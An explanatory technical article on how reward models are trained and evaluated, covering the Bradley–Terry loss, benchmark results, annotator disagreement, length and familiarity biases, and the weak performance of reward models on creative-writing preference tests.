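# Reward models as measures of response quality in creative and specialised work

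## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers train it on preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another AI model judged to be better. After training, developers use the score in place of the judge's decision. Scoring takes little computation, so a developer can score millions of responses that nobody will read. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe the output as a value proportional to "(some aspects of) the quality of the input text", so the score may not reflect every aspect of quality.

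Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that people rate highly. Developers can do without them for some tasks, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) points out that general tasks cannot be checked this way, so training on them still depends on a learned score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of a request for an engaging story, where no simple check can verify creativity, pace or plot.

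### From two responses to a label

Suppose a prompt asks for a short poem about a harbour, and two language models write poems A and B. In the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, which holds 40,476 such comparisons, three to five annotators would judge the pair independently. Each would rate it from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better), with no zero, and explain the rating in a sentence or two.

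Suppose four annotators compare responses A and B, where negative ratings favour A and positive ratings favour B, and they give −2, −2, −1 and +2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most (−2, −2 and −1), average them and round to the nearest integer. The result is −2, so A becomes the "chosen" response and B the "rejected" one, and the label does not show that one annotator preferred B. If the three closest ratings span more than two points, the researchers drop the pair because they consider the task too subjective or think annotators missed something important. They also exclude pairs that average out to zero from training.

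This is a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but it removes some of the cases where readers differ, and such cases may be common with poems. Wang, He and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset that keeps several judgments for each pair, and found that annotators preferred different responses in 45.64% of the examples.

Annotators' qualifications also vary. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference needed a relevant degree to label the science and engineering part (12.2% of the data) and work experience in software to label the code part (21.9%). The requirements for the general part (46.0%) were lower, and the dataset has no separate part for fiction, law or medicine. Many other datasets use few human labels or none. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two collections, one of which consists of about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and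 colleagues (2025) trained on 26 million pairs. People verified a small core, and language models and earlier reward models did the rest of the labelling and filtering.

### From the label to a score

The usual way to turn labels into scores goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of response A. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

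P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability gives the loss for a pair in which annotators chose A:

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

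Suppose annotators preferred poem A to poem B, and the untrained model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability that a reader prefers A is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31, so a training step raises A's score and lowers B's, with a gradient of magnitude 0.31 on each. If later steps widen the gap to 2.0, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the two starting scores had been reversed, the loss would have been 1.17 and the gradient more than twice as large. The formula uses only which poem the annotators preferred, not how much better they thought it was, unless the developer adds a term for that.

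The original Bradley-Terry method estimated one strength for each competitor from the results of many contests. Reward modelling is harder because a single neural network must score every combination of prompt and response, including those absent from its training data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling (2024)* notes that existing statistical theory does not directly apply for this reason.

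When readers disagree and a share p of them prefers A, the average loss is smallest where σ(gap) = p, so training pushes the gap towards log(p / (1 − p)). That gap is 0.85 when 70% of readers prefer A and 2.94 when 95% do. The gap therefore measures how predictable the preference is, not how much better A is. A misspelt title that every reader notices can produce a large gap, while an invented precedent in a legal memo, which one reader in five catches, can produce a small gap or even one that favours the worse memo.

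The model also makes assumptions about preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* lists several: the model has no outcome for "equally good", it assumes preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), and it reduces every dimension of quality to one number.

### What training leaves undetermined

The loss contains only differences between scores, and both scores in a difference belong to the same prompt. Now take any trained reward model r and build a second one by adding an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

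r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For any two responses to x,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The offset cancels, so both models assign the same probability to every label in the dataset and have the same loss, whatever function c is. No number of preference pairs of this kind can distinguish them. Statisticians know a simpler version of this problem well. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model (2026)* states that adding one constant to all scores leaves every probability unchanged, so the scores are not identifiable without a further constraint. Reward model scores are much less constrained, because a different constant can be added for each prompt.

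If a reward model scores two poems 7 and 6, and two drafts of a contract clause 7 and 9, it predicts that the first poem will be preferred to the second with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and the second draft to the first with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Subtracting 5 from both poems' scores and adding 3 to both drafts' scores gives 2 and 1 for the poems and 10 and 12 for the drafts. Both probabilities stay the same, so the model fits the labels as well as before. In the original scores, the better poem and the worse draft both received a 7. The training data can't show whether that poem is as good a poem as the draft is a draft, or what that comparison would mean.

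Because a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, its offsets c(x) cannot vary freely from one prompt to the next. They presumably depend on the network's starting weights and on which kinds of prompt it represents similarly, but nothing in the loss makes them follow quality. A given model's scores may still be comparable across certain prompts, though showing this would require a different kind of evidence, such as absolute ratings on a common standard. Subtracting a running average from the scores, a common step in training, does not supply that evidence, because it removes one overall constant and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

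For the same reason, a single score is not the probability that the response is good. Getting such a probability requires an additional calibration step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models (2026)*. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) compared several kinds of scorer on six benchmarks but left the reward model out of one of them, HaluEval. That benchmark requires a yes-or-no verdict on whether a single response contains invented content, and a preference score does not define such a verdict.

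### Three kinds of scorer

The scorer described so far is a **scalar reward model**, also called a discriminative reward model or a sequence classifier. It is usually a language model whose final layer, which normally predicts the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. It scores each response in a pair separately.

A **generative reward model** keeps the ability to write text. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that receives an instruction, the prompt and both responses. Training raises the probability that the model's next word is the label of the better response, "A" or "B". If Z(A) and Z(B) are the network's raw outputs for the two labels, the loss when A is better is −log σ(Z(A) − Z(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry form again, although here each output depends on both responses. Other versions write out reasoning before the verdict.

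To score one response on its own, GRAM first generates a reference response to the same prompt. It then estimates the probability that the new response beats the reference, averaged over both orders of presentation, to give a score between 0 and 1. This score is not absolute, because it depends on how good the reference for that prompt is. A score of 0.7 is less impressive for a contract compared with a weak reference than for a poem compared with a strong one.

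An **LLM judge** is a general-purpose language model that a developer instructs to rate or compare responses, without training it for that task. It can follow new criteria as soon as someone writes them down, but its verdicts may also shift for irrelevant reasons. In Nandakishore's tests, Qwen3-8B, a prompted model with 8 billion parameters, changed its decision in 21.9% of cases when the responses were the same but their order was reversed. A scalar reward model of the same size did so in 0.2% of cases, as expected, because it scores responses one at a time.

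It is less clear which kind generalises best. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained scalar and generative models on the same data. The scalar model was more accurate on test pairs from that dataset, but the generative model did better on pairs from other sources. The researchers call the result preliminary, and scalar models trained on far more data have since achieved some of the strongest published scores.

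Developers put the scores to several uses:

- choosing an answer, by generating n responses and returning the one with the highest score (best-of-n);
- filtering data, by keeping the high-scoring examples for later training;
- routing, by sending a request to a stronger model or a person when the score of a cheap answer is low;
- training, by adjusting a language model so that its responses score higher;
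- ranking models, by comparing the average scores of their responses to a shared set of prompts.

Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. When a filter or router applies one threshold to all prompts, c(x) does not cancel and can affect the decision.

### Pairwise accuracy and the general benchmarks

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. The prompt-dependent offset c(x) has no effect on accuracy, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change which is higher. A model with 100% accuracy could therefore still produce scores that are useless for comparing responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a contract.

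The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first general benchmark of this kind, RewardBench, in March 2024. Ai2's *RewardBench* post lists four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. None is for creative or professional work. The designers looked for pairs of responses where there was a subtle but verifiable reason to prefer one, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other.

Top models now exceed 95% on RewardBench, but part of that success may be spurious. Wang, Zeng and colleagues observe that the chosen and rejected responses in the mathematical pairs format their final answers differently, so a model can tell them apart without doing the mathematics. Some of the Chat Hard labels also came from GPT-4, and this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench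 did not reliably bring better results on seven newer tests. Of the 20 leading models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The last column below gives the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in their published table, which averaged 84.1 over the six domains.

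| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two LLM judges both found it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, not a slightly altered one | 98.4 |
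| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | 81.2 |

No domain covers creative writing, law or medicine. The closest to specialist content is Math, about 10% of the prompts, which ranges from school geometry to college-level chemistry and calculus. Focus, about 27%, includes requests for writing, but its rejected responses are designed to be off-topic. A score of 98.4 therefore shows that the model can recognise a story that answers the request, not that it can tell a good story from a dull one. Malik and colleagues chose this design because they wanted right and wrong answers and considered preference-based labels too subjective for the benchmark.

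Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the first version. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1 on the old benchmark and 76.5 on the new one. Some of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the best response above three others instead of one. A model that gets each pair right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all three right only 0.95³ = 86% of the time. Nandakishore's measurements from October 2026 are close to this estimate. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model reached 97.6% on RewardBench and 87.6% on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain; when Nandakishore split the same RewardBench 2 items into pairs, it reached 95.0%. Scores are also nearing the maximum on a third general benchmark, RM-Bench, which tests whether style keeps a model from detecting small differences in content. In 2025, Wang,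 Zeng and colleagues gave 70.1% as the best earlier result, while *Patterning in Practice (2026)* lists a Skywork-Reward-V2 model at 96.0%.

LLM judges score lower than reward models in these comparisons. Nandakishore's larger judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 86.8% on RewardBench and 73.2% on RewardBench 2, again without Ties. But its answers were limited to 64 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and the comparison included no 2026 frontier models. The gap may be much smaller for a stronger judge with more room to reason.

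## Why does one score miss differences between tasks and between readers?

A reward model can match most of its training labels and still rank responses wrongly across a whole type of task. This can happen when developers combine preference pairs from different types of task in one dataset.

### Pooling unlike tasks

Suppose 90% of the pairs in a dataset come from functional tasks, such as summaries and emails, and 10% come from requests for poems. In each pair, one response has a conventional structure, with an introduction, tidy paragraphs and a summing-up, and the other does not. They are otherwise equally good. On functional tasks, conventional structure adds 2 to the preference logit (the log-odds that a reader prefers the response), so readers choose the conventional response with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. On poems, it subtracts 1, so they choose the conventional response with probability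 σ(−1) ≈ 0.27.

A model that ignores the task has to give conventional structure the same bonus everywhere. It fits the labels best when its predicted probability equals the share of all choices that go to the conventional response:

0.9σ(2) + 0.1σ(−1) = 0.82.

The corresponding logit is log(0.82 / 0.18), or about +1.5. On poems, this model predicts that 82% of readers will prefer the conventional version, but only 27% do, so it always gives the higher score to the version that fewer readers prefer.

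Pairwise accuracy on the pooled data barely shows how badly the model judges poems. The model agrees with 82% of all labels but only 27% of the labels for poems. If it reversed its preference for conventional structure when scoring poems, its accuracy would rise to 73% on poems but only to 87% overall. Adding a few more poems to the data would not help a model that ignores the task, because its bonus for conventional structure would become a penalty only if poems made up more than 62% of the data.

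Real reward models can take the task into account, though, because the score r(x, y) depends on the prompt x. A request for a poem is easy to recognise, and a large network can represent a rule that favours conventional structure except in poems. The Bradley–Terry model allows such a rule. If a reward model wrongly favours conventional structure in poems, the cause is its data and training, not the use of a single score.

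In the example, learning the exception reduces the average loss from 0.47 to 0.39, so the model should learn it given enough pairs. If poems made up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the reduction would be only about 0.01. The model would also need varied examples, such as a prose poem, a eulogy and a story told as an instruction manual, to learn where the exception applies. HelpSteer3-Preference has no separate part for fiction, so it covers such cases only where they happen to appear elsewhere in its data. Even with good coverage, the labels could be wrong. Annotators who judge poems by guidelines meant for a helpful assistant may favour conventional ones, and the reward model would then learn that preference.

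### The reader is not in the input

More data of the same kind cannot solve the equivalent problem with readers, because the model's input does not identify the reader. Suppose 60% of readers prefer an ornate poem to a plain one with a logit of 2, so that each chooses it 88% of the time, and the other 40% prefer the plain poem just as strongly. The ornate poem then receives 0.6σ(2) + 0.4σ(−2) = 0.58 of all choices, and training pushes the gap between the scores towards 0.31. A million more labels from the same population would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Giving everyone the higher-scoring poem would match the reader's choice 58% of the time, compared with 88% if each reader received the poem that suits their taste.

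The gap would also be 0.31 if every reader chose the ornate poem 58% of the time. The score therefore cannot show whether readers are divided or nearly indifferent. Researchers could tell the two cases apart if the dataset recorded which annotator gave which label, but an ordinary reward model does not receive the annotator's identity. Its score can reflect a particular reader's taste only if the prompt contains a clue, such as a stated liking for plain verse.

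Taste explains only some of the disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) identified causes in 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets. Some prompts were underspecified, and the two responses followed different but valid interpretations. Annotators also differed over whether they liked paragraphs, lists or headings, and over refusals, both when a model declined for safety reasons and when it said it lacked the ability. Clearer prompts could settle many of the disagreements over interpretation, but readers would still differ over formatting.

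Like HelpSteer3-Preference, its predecessor HelpSteer2 left out many disputed cases: according to *Diverging Preferences*, the original release excluded samples with high disagreement.

### What 25 judgments per item show

Researchers need many judgments of the same response to study divided opinion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected such judgments for part of Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Around 58% of the requests call for creative content. For each of 50 prompts, 25 annotators rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 annotators compared the responses in each of 10 pairs. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

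The researchers then measured how closely the average human judgment correlated with scores from six reward models near the top of RewardBench, four LLM judges and 56 language models. They calculated the language models' scores from perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The table shows results for five scorers. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

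| Scorer | Ratings: all 750 responses | Ratings: 123 most disputed | Comparisons: all 500 pairs | Comparisons: 325 most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (reward model) | 0.462 | 0.323 | 0.404 | 0.169 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (reward model) | 0.386 | 0.353 | 0.158 | −0.001 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 0.318 | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge, overall quality) | 0.434 | 0.367 | 0.239 | 0.032 |
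| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B (perplexity) | 0.367 | 0.161 | 0.420 | 0.284 |

The correlations are modest even across all 750 responses, without selecting the disputed items. They range from 0.084 to 0.462 for the six reward models, although all six rank near the top of RewardBench. The prompt-dependent offset c(x) could explain part of the weakness, because the ratings columns mix responses to 50 different prompts. But the offset cancels in the comparisons, and five of the six models have a lower correlation on the comparisons than on the ratings, so it is unlikely to be the main explanation.

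All five scorers do worse on the disputed items. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because reward models learn mainly from examples on which annotators agree. They did not test this by training models on different data, and part of the drop would probably occur with any scorer. When readers split evenly over a pair, their average preference is close to zero, so the human averages for disputed pairs vary little and chance accounts for more of that variation. If ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the average of 25 of them has a standard error of about 0.28. The same problem affects another of the paper's tests, which removed responses with unusually high or low ratings to test the models on responses of similar quality. The strictest filter reduced the correlation for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM from 0.462 to 0.351.

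The perplexity scores offer a rough check on this explanation. On the disputed pairs, perplexity under Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B keeps about two-thirds of its correlation with human preferences, while the reward model from the same family keeps about two-fifths and the two Skywork models keep almost none. This suggests that reward models have some additional difficulty with disputed pairs. But the pattern is reversed in the ratings, where the reward model keeps 70% of its correlation and perplexity keeps 44%.

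The smallest subsets contain too few responses to support firm conclusions. On the 30 most disputed responses, the correlation for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM falls to −0.009, but the 95% margin of error for 30 independent items would be about ±0.36. The comparisons are stronger evidence because their disputed subset contains 325 pairs.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that reward models give clearly different scores to responses that people find equally good on average, so that training overvalues one of them. This may well be true, but these correlations do not test it, because a test would require the sizes of the gaps between scores. A Bradley–Terry model that fitted the labels well would give nearly equal scores to two responses that people preferred equally often.

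The paper is better known for another claim: that different language models produce strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three parts of the case for it:

- **Two clusters.** The original paper says that responses to a request for a metaphor about time form two main clusters, one around rivers and one around weaving. In data that the original researchers shared, 90.2% of the responses used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The rest were spread over many other images.
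- **The baseline.** The original paper compared the similarity of responses to one prompt with the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. Responses that express different ideas but answer the same prompt already have a similarity of about 0.7. Measured against this stricter baseline, some excess similarity remains.
- **The remedy.** The original paper concludes that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt also increased measured diversity.

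Schaeffer and colleagues examined the responses and their similarity, but did not test the human judgments or the reward models' scores. Their reanalysis therefore neither challenges nor confirms the finding that correlations weaken where annotators disagree.

### Shortcuts in the labels

Annotators can also agree for reasons that have little to do with quality. Suppose they choose the longer response in 60% of training pairs. Whatever their reason, a reward model can lower its loss by adding log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 to the longer response's score. This bonus is small and rarely changes the ranking when the model detects other differences between two responses. But when it detects none, it ranks the longer response higher every time, even though annotators preferred the longer one only 60% of the time.

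The effect of length on a reward model's score matters most where the model is weakest. If the model can't distinguish a sound legal argument from an unsound one, or a fresh image from a stale one, length may determine which response scores higher.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied how such biases pass from data to models. Earlier work had found that length correlates with preference labels and that models disproportionately favour long or list-formatted responses. The researchers changed one feature of a response at a time and measured how far models' preferences diverged from people's. They also traced the biases to imbalances between the chosen and rejected responses in the training data of widely used reward models. They concluded that standard RLHF can magnify subtle patterns in the data.

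Flattery can enter the labels in the same way if annotators favour responses that praise them or confirm their beliefs, a tendency called sycophancy. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote between chatbots' answers, lists sycophancy among the known biases of preference data. It also mentions prefix bias, the outsized influence of a response's opening on the choice. The speed of a response may also affect votes, because people may perceive a faster answer as more fluent or reliable. A reward model receives only the text, so it can't learn about speed directly. But if faster chatbots have a recognisable style, it could learn to favour that style.

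It is often hard to tell whether a preference for a style is a bias, because a longer explanation may be more complete and a list may be easier to use. *compar:IA* notes that in open-ended conversations the effect of style is difficult to separate from genuine preference. The pooling example suggests that a bonus for lists may reflect what readers want on functional tasks but become an error when the model applies it to a short story.

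### A preference for the familiar

For creative work, perhaps the most important shortcut is familiarity. People tend to prefer text that resembles what they have read before, which produces a pattern in preference data that researchers have called **typicality bias**. Suppose each unit of log-probability adds 0.5 to the logit of an annotator's preference for a text. If two closing lines for a poem are equally good but one is ten times as probable, the more probable line gains 0.5 × log(10) = 1.15. Annotators would then choose it 76% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their labels would score it higher.

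*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse, the tendency of trained language models to give a narrow range of responses. It also cites a study by Liu that traced the narrowing to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, preserved diversity. These results fit the idea that preference labels favour familiar responses, though the training method itself could also contribute.

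The Infinity-Chat results give some further support. Over the 500 pairs, perplexity scores from every language model in the published results correlated more strongly with human preferences (at least 0.314) than five of the six reward models did (0.246 or less). Assuming that the researchers gave more predictable text the higher score, annotators tended to prefer the more predictable response. Predictability may partly reflect other qualities, including length and coherence, so the correlation does not prove that annotators valued familiarity itself.

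LLM judges have related biases. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which a judge model favours well-known material over a response that follows the instruction precisely. If a user asks for a proverb with its meaning reversed, such a judge might prefer a response that repeats the original proverb. The paper also describes judges that favour a response that continues the supplied text over one that follows the instruction. If a writer pastes in the opening of a story and asks for criticism, such a judge might prefer a response that continues the story.

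*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews similar findings. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges seem to prefer their own writing because they prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Tutone and colleagues found that a judge of creative writing preferred a typical AI style to the unpredictability of human writing.

If LLM judges favour familiar text, preference training may not be the main reason. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Much of that preference may therefore come from elsewhere, such as the original training to predict text. Scalar reward models could be different, because they learn their scores directly from preference labels.

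A preference for predictable text is also partly justified. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. More random sampling increases incoherence more than novelty, and quality falls at both extremes of probability. So a reward model that favours familiar text will correctly reject a lot of nonsense. But it may misjudge competent drafts when the better one is better because it departs from the usual phrasing.

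### Errors that annotators can see

Annotators agree more easily about some differences than others. Suppose 95% of them would reject a response with a glaring error, while a difference in style divides them 60 to 40. If a developer uses four annotators and keeps only unanimous pairs, 81% of the pairs with the error will survive but only 16% of the pairs that differ in style. A dataset that began with equal numbers of both would then contain about five times as many error pairs as style pairs. Real filters are usually less strict, but they also remove a larger share of the style pairs. A test set filtered the same way will also underrepresent style. WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark for creative writing, tries to avoid this by comparing texts without obvious differences in correctness.

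When judging a response takes expertise, annotators may also agree on the wrong answer. Suppose a legal memo cites an invented precedent, and the one reader in five who catches it always chooses a sound memo instead. The other 80% of readers miss it, and 70% of them prefer the flawed memo because it reads more smoothly. The sound memo then receives only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of the choices. With three annotators per pair, the majority label will favour the flawed memo 59% of the time. A reward model that fits the individual choices will score the flawed memo about 0.24 higher, and collecting more labels from the same mix of readers won't correct the error.

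Better-qualified annotators would catch more invented precedents, so this failure is easier to fix than a difference in taste. Better qualifications don't fully solve the problem, though, because surface features may sway even clinicians who choose between medical answers.

### Several qualities and one number

A response can be better in one way and worse in another, even when all readers agree. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models represent different qualities at once. Its benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

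MRMBench tests the numbers that a scalar reward model's final layer combines in a weighted sum to produce the score, rather than the score itself. Huo and colleagues call this long list of numbers the preference representation, h. They left the reward model unchanged and trained a new classifier on h for each dimension, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled examples. They then tested whether the classifier could predict the labels of about 1,000 new responses. The harder version of the benchmark has three labels for each dimension, such as "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct".

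If a classifier detects a quality with high accuracy, h contains information about that quality, but the final layer may not use it. Low accuracy is probably more informative about the score, because the classifier and the final layer both use weighted sums of the same numbers. If a classifier trained to detect correctness cannot do so, the score is unlikely to track correctness well.

The table shows the accuracies (in per cent) of four reward models on the harder version.

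| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 79.8 | 72.8 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 | 65.3 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 70.1 | 68.6 | 43.8 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 66.6 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 45.5 | 71.7 | 27.2 | 21.5 | 38.2 | 62.1 |

No reward model in the study ranked high on every dimension. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average in the main results and led on harmlessness and correctness, but several models beat it on coherence and verbosity. RM-Gemma-2B was almost as good as the leaders at helpfulness but far behind them on most other dimensions. All the models did poorly on correctness, which matters a great deal in professional work, and the best accuracy there was 51.5%.

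Huo and colleagues suggest that the preference data may cover some dimensions heavily and others too little, or that current training methods may not balance several dimensions well at once. The first explanation resembles the pooling problem. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

Some of the differences in rank are also too small to mean much. With about 1,000 test responses, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap between 59.6% and 61.3% on complexity could easily be chance. In the easier, two-label version, five reward models have the same 90.9% accuracy on complexity. Their classifiers may have given nearly every response the most common label, which would make the result weak evidence about the models. The larger gaps, on harmlessness and correctness, are more convincing. The models in the main results are also fairly small,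 with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and newer or larger ones may do better.

To test whether these accuracies matter in practice, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train the same language model. On every dimension, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the trained model's performance. But the reward models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and almost any measure that improves with more data would show a similar correlation.

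The researchers also examined which qualities seemed to influence individual scores. For each dimension, they grouped the representations of labelled responses into clusters and measured how far a new response lay from the centre of each. A prompt about making a pipe bomb, for instance, fell close to the harmlessness clusters. Some ordinary responses were far from all the clusters, which suggests that their scores depended on something outside the six dimensions. When the researchers left such responses out of training, the language model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for standard training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. The scores for these responses therefore seem to have been less reliable. The six dimensions do not include originality, narrative voice or the soundness of a legal argument, so the method may discard responses that stand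 out in these ways.

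## How well do reward models judge creative writing?

Published accuracies for reward models on creative writing range from about 50%, which is chance, to above 80%. Much of the spread comes from how each test defines the better text. Researchers have used ratings by trained annotators, readers' votes, professional writers' edits and counts of the instructions a text follows. A reward model that does well by one of these measures can fail by another.

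### A test without obvious errors

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise the better of two texts when neither contains an obvious error. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 preference pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres: functional documents, promotional writing, non-fiction, fiction, humour, poetry, scripts and role-play.

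Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. One prompt asks for a modern poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt.

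Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, rated responses after eight hours of training. On their scale from 0 to 3, a 1 means formulaic, a 2 means competent but predictable, and a 3 means creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much.

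The researchers tested 21 scorers on these pairs. The averages below give the two languages equal weight.

| Kind of scorer | Models | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
| Generative reward models that reason first | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

The scalar models scored 52.7%, while one generative model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors, and that judging style may require a model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

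### What the published results support

This contrast compares an average of eight results with the best of six. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.3% in Chinese. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, a model of the same series and size that also writes out its reasoning before its verdict, scored only 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B scored 62.5% in English, almost exactly the same as RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model half its size. Written reasoning therefore cannot fully explain the 81.8%.

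That score is still striking. With 1,200 pairs, its 95% margin of error is only about 2 percentage points, and the model reached 89.6% on English fiction. The comparison does not show why this model does well on this test, because the models differ in more than whether they reason.

The scalar average has two problems. Nvidia built one of the four models, AceMath-7B, to judge mathematics, so it is a strange choice for judging poems. Its English results are also almost identical to those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which has nearly four times as many parameters and comes from another developer. The two models have the same average (46.8%), the same standard deviation, and the same scores to the decimal in every genre except functional documents, where they scored 48.0% and 49.0%. Someone probably copied one row into the other by mistake. The other two scalar models scored 53.1% and 62.6%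 in English.

Ying and colleagues also describe the 52.7% average as statistically indistinguishable from chance, but averaging hides results on both sides of 50%. For a model that guesses on 1,200 pairs, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1200), or 1.4 percentage points. RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% in English is almost nine standard errors above 50%, so that model clearly detects something that annotators value. The 46.8% in the duplicated rows is about two standard errors below 50%. If that result is genuine, at least one of the models slightly prefers the responses that annotators liked less.

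The paper also claims that reward models are very unstable across genres. The best-known example is Chinese poetry, where AceMath-7B scored 18.2% and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8%. Each accuracy must come from a whole number of correct answers, so the percentages indicate roughly how many pairs a genre contains. These two scores fit 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 11 is roughly 5% to 48%, so AceMath-7B could be anywhere from slightly worse than chance to almost always wrong on Chinese poetry.

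A model that guesses on 11 pairs will get at most 2 or at least 9 of them right with probability

2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹ = 0.065.

Chinese scripts also seem to have only 11 pairs. With 21 scorers and two such genres, the paper reports 42 results. Guessing alone would produce about three results this extreme, and there are four. The paper says that each of its 51 finer categories has at least 20 pairs in each language, but that would require 1,020 Chinese pairs, and there are only 600.

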